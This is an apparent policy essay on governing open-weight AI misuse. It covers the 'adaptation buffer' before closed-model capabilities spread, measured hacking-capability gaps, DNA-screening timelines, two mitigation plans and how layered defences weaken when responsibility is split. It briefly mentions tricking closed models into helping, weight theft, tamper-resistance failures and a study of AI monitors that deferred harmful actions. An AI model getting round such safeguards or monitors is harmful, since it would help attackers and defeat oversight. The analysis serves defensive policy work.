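Closed models usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else some warning. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this warning period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when anyone can get it. This resembles the original military idea of defence in depth, in which defenders accept losing the forward position and use the time they gain.

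Toner's argument depends on the fact that training the most capable model of the day costs more each year, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so a government that wanted to keep that ability from spreading would have to control more and more people and machines. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

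*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that limits on what models can do will become less feasible and less effective over time. It draws a comparison with climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent. It cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate finance.

Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying open releases, which Toner supports as long as the delay is limited and aimed at particular dangers. Researchers can also lengthen it by spotting a capability sooner, for example with uplift trials.

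The best measurements of hacking ability come from AISI. In July 2026 it put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In its December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so defenders had about five months before a comparable model was openly available. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability available to everyone has risen.

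The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by model and skill. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models at hacking, although sceptics had rated its general ability about level with the best public models of early 2026. A defender who estimated the time remaining from general test scores would have been too pessimistic in this case and could be too optimistic in others.

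Five months is long enough for a well-run company to install patches and tighten its monitoring, but far too short for slower defences. The companies that screen DNA orders needed ten months to get a software patch written and distributed. The American rules on DNA purchases will take full effect about 29 months after the president's order. If governments wait for a closed model to demonstrate a biological capability before starting such work, they will finish long after an open-weight model has matched it.

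Governments would have to act on forecasts instead. Toner thought the buffer for biology had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The trial with 153 novices that began later, in summer 2025, found no significant benefit from the models of the time. That suggests the warning came early, which is what a government with a 29-month timetable needs. Some preparation based on early warnings will turn out to be unnecessary, though better disease monitoring and vaccine production would be useful anyway.

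Distillation from a rival's model can shorten a buffer, because it spares a developer some of the work of discovery. The Decoder reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and suggests that this could explain Kimi K3's weak results at hacking. If so, distillation shortens the lead in general ability more than the lead in hacking.

Theft of a closed model's weights would end the buffer immediately. Someone could also invent a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, a possibility Toner raises. And an attacker who can trick a closed model into helping doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one.

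Secrecy also reduces the time available to prepare defences, because a laboratory may use its best model internally for months before announcing it. Hospitals and DNA suppliers cannot prepare during those months if nobody outside the company knows about the model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that the relevant period runs from when a laboratory tells governments about a dangerous capability to when malicious or irresponsible people get it.

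Toner does not promise that adaptation will be enough. She is not optimistic if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Even so, she would rather use the available time to adapt than try to stop the technology's spread permanently.

### Two plans for the same problem

Two of the more complete plans for open-weight models, both from 2025, come from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels and from AISI. Both recommend combining measures because no single one is reliable.

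UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates a list of measures by its technical staff's best guess of how well each works. The two rated highest are careful selection of training data, which reduces the danger, and audits with full access to the model, which measure it. The paper also suggests that if a release turns out badly, the developer could stop offering the model and publish a safer replacement, so that most people have less reason to use the old one. That could work for ordinary users, but people intent on misuse would keep the old model because it is less safe.

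Proposals from the Centre for Future Generations cover more of society. Petropoulos and colleagues describe three pillars that should reinforce one another: stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and clear thresholds for open release. In the longer report, Özcan and colleagues divide the work among model developers and funders, evaluators, and the governments and agencies that put protections in place. They would let only verified researchers download models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, much as UK Biobank and other medical databases restrict access to their data. Others could use a model in a closed test environment without receiving its weights. The report also calls for national agencies to rehearse attacks that combine several methods, and acknowledges that some models may never be safe enough to release.

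AISI's plan is stronger on the first and fifth requirements, because it includes the question of which measures survive tampering and ranks testing of altered models near the top of its priorities. It has little on banks, DNA suppliers or hospitals, so a country that followed it alone would have few outer layers. Özcan and colleagues do better on owners, incident reports and outer layers, but their technical hopes have held up less well. For example, they named TAR as promising, but it did poorly in TamperBench.

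Model weights that only verified users can download could still leak, as the first Llama's did. UK Biobank's data could in principle leak the same way, but unlike medical records, a leaked model could help someone write malware.

Neither plan includes a way to estimate how often its measures would fail together. AISI says its measures can reduce risk "especially in combination", which is reasonable, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a release needs to know how large that reduction is.

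### When everyone relies on everyone else

Layered mitigation can give each party a reason to do less. A developer can leave the problem to DNA suppliers, the suppliers can wait for governments to write rules, and governments can ask developers to be responsible. Partnership on AI cites studies suggesting that complex supply chains lead to "responsibility falling through the cracks".

Small lapses in each layer compound quickly. Four independent layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time let through 1 attempt in 10,000. If each layer's owner relaxes because the other three are there, and the failure rates rise to 30 per cent, the four together let through about 1 in 120, even though each layer still stops most attempts.

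In Yang's study, one of the AI judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking or allowing them, but the test system had no human reviewer. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted those actions as stopped or missed.

With a closed model, one company can run most of the layers, which Partnership on AI notes may simplify accountability but centralizes control. An open-weight model's layers will belong to many parties whether or not anyone calls this defence in depth, so dropping the idea would not bring back a single responsible owner. The better reply to the objection is to specify what each party is responsible for. Partnership on AI's 2024 workshop took a first step by listing 15 measures and naming the main actor for each, such as the developer for filtering training data. However, the list is voluntary, and actors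 face no consequences for ignoring it.

International standards give the operator of a nuclear plant the prime responsibility for safety, however many backups and inspectors there are. Makers of aircraft and medical devices likewise bear the burden of proving that their products stay within the regulator's limits. They must present a structured argument with evidence, which the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls a safety case.

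A similar rule could let a developer of open-weight models count a layer in its favour only if somebody has agreed to run that layer and it has been tested against the kind of user in question. The developer can't run a bank's fraud checks or a supplier's screening, so a public body would have to test those and publish the results. The rule would still stop developers from taking credit for protection that doesn't exist yet. In December 2026, for example, a developer could not justify releasing a model with serious biological abilities by pointing to American DNA screening, which still has large gaps.
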